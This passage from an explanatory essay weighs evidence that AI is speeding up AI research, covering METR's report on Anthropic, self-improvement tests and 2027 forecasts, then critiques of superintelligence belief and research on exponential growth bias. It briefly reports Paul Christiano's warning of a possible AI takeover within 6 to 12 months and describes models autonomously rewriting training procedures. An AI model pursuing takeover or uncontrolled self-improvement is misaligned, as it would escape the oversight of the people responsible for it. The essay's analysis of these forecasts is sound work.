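| 0.8 | 5 times | – |
| 1 or more | keeps rising | – |

In this model, AI can double the pace of progress without causing an explosion. As long as b/d is below 1, the pace rises to a new level and stays there. METR's central estimate is that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a b/d of about 0.4. The low end of METR's range, 1.3 times as fast, falls within Naam's estimate, and the high end corresponds to a b/d slightly above 0.5.

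The model is too simple to settle the dispute. Anthropic's pace may still be rising towards its new level, in which case the feedback is stronger than 0.4. The feedback can also get stronger as AI takes over more of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues thought it had been getting stronger. Near the threshold, small changes in b/d have a large effect. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 would double the pace.

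Naam's evidence that progress had not sped up is now less convincing, because he relied on public measures and on OpenAI's records up to July, while METR saw models that no outsider could have measured. His point about autonomy still holds. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. McCandlish took the report to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

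METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as Anthropic provided more information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the obstacles, the part of the report most relevant to Naam's argument.

### Whether AI can learn research judgement

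The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at research as suddenly as it did at mathematics. In remarks quoted by Noahpinion, he argues that both fields reward persistence and the ability to combine ideas from different areas, and that computers can check the results in both. In subjects where AI could practise on thousands of problems with checkable answers, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Patel says current systems work at about 10 times human speed. Since they don't stop for nights and weekends, he reckons each automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

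The comparison with mathematics works best for improvements that a short test can confirm. Other ideas need expensive experiments on large models, and a faster researcher will have more of these ideas than the company can afford to test. The ability to choose the few worth testing, which AI researchers call "research taste", is therefore very valuable.

Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, had doubted that AI would acquire this judgement as quickly as it learned to code. On 12 October he moved his forecast for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027, partly because of results on a test of research judgement called TasteVal. therandomarchivist reports two rates of improvement on the test. On a measure based on the computing power used for experiments, performance had recently doubled about every three months, which would give a 16-fold improvement in a year. On a stricter measure,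 the quality of the final result for a fixed budget, it doubled every 14.6 months, which would give less than a twofold improvement in a year.

Other tests show AI systems carrying out whole pieces of research. In RSI Arena, researchers gave ten AI agents a budget for experiments and a "base" model, which can continue a text but has not learned to act as an assistant. All ten agents turned it into a working assistant. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76 per cent of the gap between the base model and an existing assistant. This is impressive for an agent working alone, but people had already built the assistant it was trying to match.

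OpenAI published newer evidence on 17 November, in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the card, Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to outsiders with a rating of High for self-improvement. In one test, Astra rewrote the training procedure for a small language model and cut the training time by an average of 43 per cent. GPT-6.2 Sol, which did not receive the rating, cut it by 15 per cent.

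Cutting the time by 43 per cent means that training runs 1.75 times as fast. A gain of that size on OpenAI's largest models would be worth an enormous amount, but the test used short experiments on a single kind of graphics chip. It shows that the model can find improvements when each attempt is quick and easy to score, which is also where Patel's argument is strongest. How many such improvements carry over to models that take months to train is unclear from this test.

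### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report changed many forecasts within days. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which had published the *AI 2027* scenario, released an update called "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". All six of the project's researchers now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as an AI that fully automates coding and has research judgement comparable to the best human AI researcher's.

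Eli Lifland, one of the six, had previously put his middle estimate at about 2030. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 per cent chance to an acceleration like the one METR found, according to Zvi. The six calculate that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. One of their extrapolations, which assumes that the recent pace continues, gives a 65 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, with July as the middle date. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

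In three days of talks and an interview with Patel, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until safety and security were much better. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures instead of its test scores. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

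These forecasts are not fully independent of one another. The AI Futures researchers said METR's report influenced them most, and Todd's figures come from the same company over much the same period. Lifland also said METR had found a nearly twofold acceleration "due to AI", although METR attributed only about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

Zvi welcomes the revisions but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and argues that many forecasters were correcting for not having believed what the companies had been telling them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

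The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If companies or governments slow it down in 2027, and no superhuman AI researcher exists at the end of that year, this will not show whether the forecasters were wrong about how AI speeds up AI research.

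## Whether the culture behind the belief counts against it

Some critics argue against the belief in superintelligence by pointing to the kind of people who hold it. In a 2016 talk published on Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski imagines visitors in robes and beads who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. If you take what he calls the inside view, you question them and judge their answers, and they may persuade you completely. If you take the outside view, you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude that they belong to a cult. He thinks people should take the outside view of believers in superintelligence too.

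### Religion, grandiosity and string theory

Cegłowski considers the belief a religion that suits atheists. He says its followers expect to build something with the powers of God instead of starting with a God, and that they think it will be kind if its programmers do their job and a devil if they don't. He counts four ways in which the belief promises immortality, including scanned brains and simulated copies of the dead. He adds that believers feel they must act at once and that they need money.

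Cegłowski also objects to arguments that rest on enormous numbers of future lives. If a trillion future lives depend on AI, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them counts for as much as saving a thousand people for certain. By that arithmetic, hardly any other problem is worth a programmer's time. He remembers communists excusing shortages in a similar way, by saying they had to fix the world first.

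His best-known charge is that "AI risk is string theory for computer programmers". String theory is a mathematical account of what matter is made of, and physicists have not been able to test it. He meant that AI risk is fun to think about but can't be tested by experiment, so nothing stops people from reasoning their way to preposterous conclusions. He adds that enthusiasts admire outlandish ideas because holding them takes courage.

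Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had made the religious comparison in more detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both describe a flawed world that will soon give way to a perfect one, where people will live in new and better bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new body is a machine that holds a person's mind. Geraci also thought such books helped win prestige and money for robotics. He was explaining why the ideas appeal to people, which doesn't settle whether anyone can build the machines.

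The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil well. According to *Making AI Inevitable*, he calls the singularity our "destiny" and expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it saturates the universe. In a documentary about his life, he answered the question of whether God exists with "Not yet". The comparison fits others less well. Good's 1965 argument, for example, doesn't depend on an afterlife. Forecasters have also changed their dates in both directions. Moravec postponed his by more than forty years, as a disappointed prophet might, but within two years Ajeya Cotra moved hers earlier, from the 2050s to 2040, which a prophet trying to avoid being proved wrong would not do.

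### Money and temperament

Karpf's thesis that faith in acceleration underlies Silicon Valley's politics also explains the belief in terms of the people who hold it. *Making AI Inevitable* collects several similar explanations. Marc Andreessen, an influential AI investor, dismisses people who fear AI as naive or self-interested, and suspects some company heads of wanting regulation to keep out competitors. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace optimism about technology to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped start the boom in neural networks, thinks optimists and pessimists differ mainly in mood, and attributes his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

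All of these explanations could be partly true, but they aren't evidence of how fast AI is improving. It is just as easy to explain Andreessen's views this way, since he profits if governments leave AI companies alone.

Money explains the belief better among companies that are selling shares than among the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked for slower progress, which would probably cost many of them money. That is good evidence that they were sincere, though they could still be mistaken.

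### Most people underestimate compounding

Psychologists have found a common error in the opposite direction, which is to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people an index of air pollution for the years 1970 to 1974 (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to guess the value for 1979. Each value is between two and three times the one before, and growth at the latest rate would take the index past 20,000. Someone who adds the last yearly rise, 93, for each of the five remaining years gets 613.

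*Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reports that in some versions of an experiment on estimating exponential growth, 90 per cent of participants guessed less than half the correct answer, and two thirds guessed less than a tenth. Drawing the data as a curve didn't help. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that where the true curve is e^(bx), people's guesses roughly follow e^(βbx), with β typically below 0.2. At 0.2, people treat a quantity that grows by 172 per cent a year as if it grew by 22 per cent.

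Economists have looked for the same error in household finances. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) define exponential growth bias as a tendency "to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". They measured it with a question about interest rates from American household surveys of 1977 and 1983 (Levy and Tasoff, *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*). The more biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other differences between households.

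Loan questions are only a rough guide to how people think about technology. If someone borrows $1,000 and repays $1,200 in twelve equal monthly instalments, the yearly interest rate is about 35 per cent. People who answer 20 per cent do so largely because they forget that the debt shrinks every month, and a forecast about chips involves nothing equivalent.

The 1975 experiment also had flaws. Teichman and Zamir report a recent critique by Hanjo Hamann, who showed that the series was not truly exponential and that pollution need not grow exponentially. A participant who expected the growth to slow could therefore give a low answer without making an arithmetic mistake. People who disagree about AI also often disagree about whether growth will slow, rather than about the arithmetic.

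Later studies avoid that problem. With compound interest, the rate is fixed, and people still underestimate the result. In March 2020, Americans even underestimated growth that had already happened. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports that participants asked for the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days put the growth 45.7 per cent too low on average. This supports Julian Schrittwieser's comparison between people who dismissed the virus and people who dismiss AI, at least as a description of how people react to early growth.

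### Whether engineers escape the bias

None of these experiments tested working engineers or programmers, and there are some reasons to expect engineers to do better. One is that they usually talk about doubling times. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, described the same epidemic to two groups of students, none of them from mathematics or physics. The correct answer to one question was about a million cases. The group told that cases grew by 26 per cent a day gave a median guess of 15,000. The group told that cases doubled every three days gave a median guess of 256,000, which was much closer but still far too low.

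Programmers also hear about falling prices, and Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people make smaller errors when a series falls than when it rises. Experience may help too. In one comparison, Israelis judged compound inflation better than Canadians did, possibly because they had lived through hyperinflation. Programmers who bought computers during the decades of Moore's law had similar experience of exponential change.

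Mathematical training has a less certain effect. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found less bias among those of its 521 participants who knew more mathematics. But Teichman and Zamir cite a study in which advanced students of economics and business still showed the bias, though less than other students. People also tend to overrate their accuracy, according to *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019), so an engineer's confidence in judging exponential growth is weak evidence of accuracy.

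Engineers might even overestimate exponential growth, because they often use logarithmic charts. Participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* made fairly accurate predictions from such charts. Those in *Is my visualization better than yours?* underestimated growth on ordinary charts but overestimated it on logarithmic ones.

Correcting the bias also does less for the engineers' case than it may seem to, because the experiments test whether people can work out what follows if growth continues, not whether they can tell when it will stop. In another of Wagenaar's experiments, participants watched duckweed spread exponentially across a pond and overestimated how long it would take to reach its limit, when it covered the surface. An engineer who understands compounding should expect AI to improve a great deal if the trend lasts, but should also expect the cost of training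 to reach the limits of what companies can pay sooner than intuition suggests.

### What the origin of a belief can show

A belief can be true even if people hold it for bad reasons. Someone who expected chips to improve only because they found *Wired* exciting would still have been right about chips. But where a belief came from matters when people cite the number of believers as evidence.

Suppose people in some field get questions of this kind right 60 per cent of the time. If ten of them reach the same answer independently, the odds that it is right go up by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If all ten got the answer from the same book, their agreement counts as only one opinion, and the odds go up by a factor of 1.5.

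Many leading believers shared their sources. Shane Legg took the idea from Kurzweil, Yudkowsky took it from Vinge, and many others then learned it on LessWrong. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests. This reduces only the weight of their opinions, and METR's measurements of AI systems would be just as reliable if everyone at METR had read the same books.

The same test should apply to sceptics, since they can also copy one another's opinions and some have reputations to protect. A programmer whose skills would lose value if machines kept improving has a reason to hope that they stop. When Cegłowski played down AI in 2014, he was relying on what he took to be expert opinion.

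### When to distrust a persuasive argument

Cegłowski supports the outside view with an essay by Scott Alexander called "Epistemic Learned Helplessness". As a young man, Alexander read alternative histories by cranks. Each history convinced him, and then the rebuttal convinced him just as thoroughly. Since the histories contradicted one another, he decided he was too easily persuaded to trust his own judgement of such arguments.

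This can be a reasonable conclusion, depending on how much more often true ideas come with a convincing argument than false ones do. Suppose you give an idea a 10 per cent chance of being true, then hear an argument for it in which you can find no mistake. If nine in ten true ideas come with such an argument, but six in ten false ones do too, the chance rises only to 14 per cent. If instead only one in ten false ideas does, the chance rises to 50 per cent.

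A specialist who can spot most bad arguments is therefore right to be persuaded by a good one, while a newcomer may be right to remain unconvinced. Distrust is most reasonable when the listener can't check the steps, and when acting on the conclusion would require large sacrifices and be hard to undo. It is less reasonable when the argument leads to predictions that anyone can check within a year or two. Alexander didn't treat his rule as a reason to ignore AI, and he reviewed Cotra's forecast in detail.

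By 2017 Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), Matthew Gray accepts that it is fair to mark an idea down for looking cranky, but only until you have heard the arguments. Many people before the Wright brothers had wrongly believed they could fly, he argues, and anyone who bet against the brothers for that reason would have lost. He adds that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and you have to look at the results to tell them apart. On grandiosity, he replies that the world has had turning points before, such as the beginnings of farming and industry.

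Gray's other example is Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder often credited with saving a billion lives. If Borlaug had predicted this, people taking the outside view would have ignored him. But Gray chose Borlaug knowing that he had succeeded, and the outside view would have been right about almost everyone else who expected to save a billion people. How often it is worth listening to such predictions depends on how much time and effort that takes. Reading the argument for superintelligence takes an afternoon, which is far less than building a career on it.

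MIRI was funded by donations from people who shared its concerns, so it was the kind of organization Cegłowski had in mind when he mentioned money. This funding is a reason to check Gray's arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Cegłowski's charges ten years later

The criticism about string theory has weakened most over time. In 2017 Gray conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem", and said that MIRI tried to state its ideas precisely enough for others to refute them. Since then METR has measured how fast AI systems are improving, and both sides of the dispute over an intelligence explosion now argue from data of this kind, which could prove either side wrong.

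The charge still holds for machines far beyond human ability, because nobody has one to test. Much of the newest evidence is also unavailable because Anthropic redacted it.

Gray listed five propositions and said he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any one of them. One is that computers can help to improve themselves, in a feedback loop with doubling times "closer to weeks than to years". AI systems now help to improve AI. But the length of the tasks they can complete has lately doubled about every four months, and people still direct the research, so the rest of the proposition is undecided.

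Cegłowski also complained that anyone who accepts the argument about AI has to accept "an entire basket" of other beliefs, including tiny machines that cure death and the colonization of the galaxy. Gray replies that these are separate beliefs, and that a person can accept one and reject the others. If so, evidence for one is not evidence for the others either. When Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, the people who expected machines to become good programmers have been proved right, but this doesn't show that anyone will live forever.

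Multiplying tiny probabilities by trillions of future lives is as doubtful as it was, but fewer arguments now depend on it. Forecasters who think a superhuman AI researcher is more likely than not to arrive in 2027 don't need to count future people to argue that the subject is important. If their estimates are far too high, the old objection becomes much stronger again.

His worry about power has become more pressing. He thought that people who expected a machine to take over the world would use that expectation to justify taking charge first, and his main example was Sam Altman. Altman's OpenAI and the other companies that build the most capable systems now also decide how much outsiders may learn about those systems. This would be a problem whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming.

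Cegłowski's practical complaint was that worrying about superintelligence distracts people from the harm ordinary AI can do, such as surveillance. Gray expected the opposite, that attention to one danger would draw attention to related ones. Neither gave evidence, and measuring what AI systems can do won't settle the disagreement, because it is about what people pay attention to.
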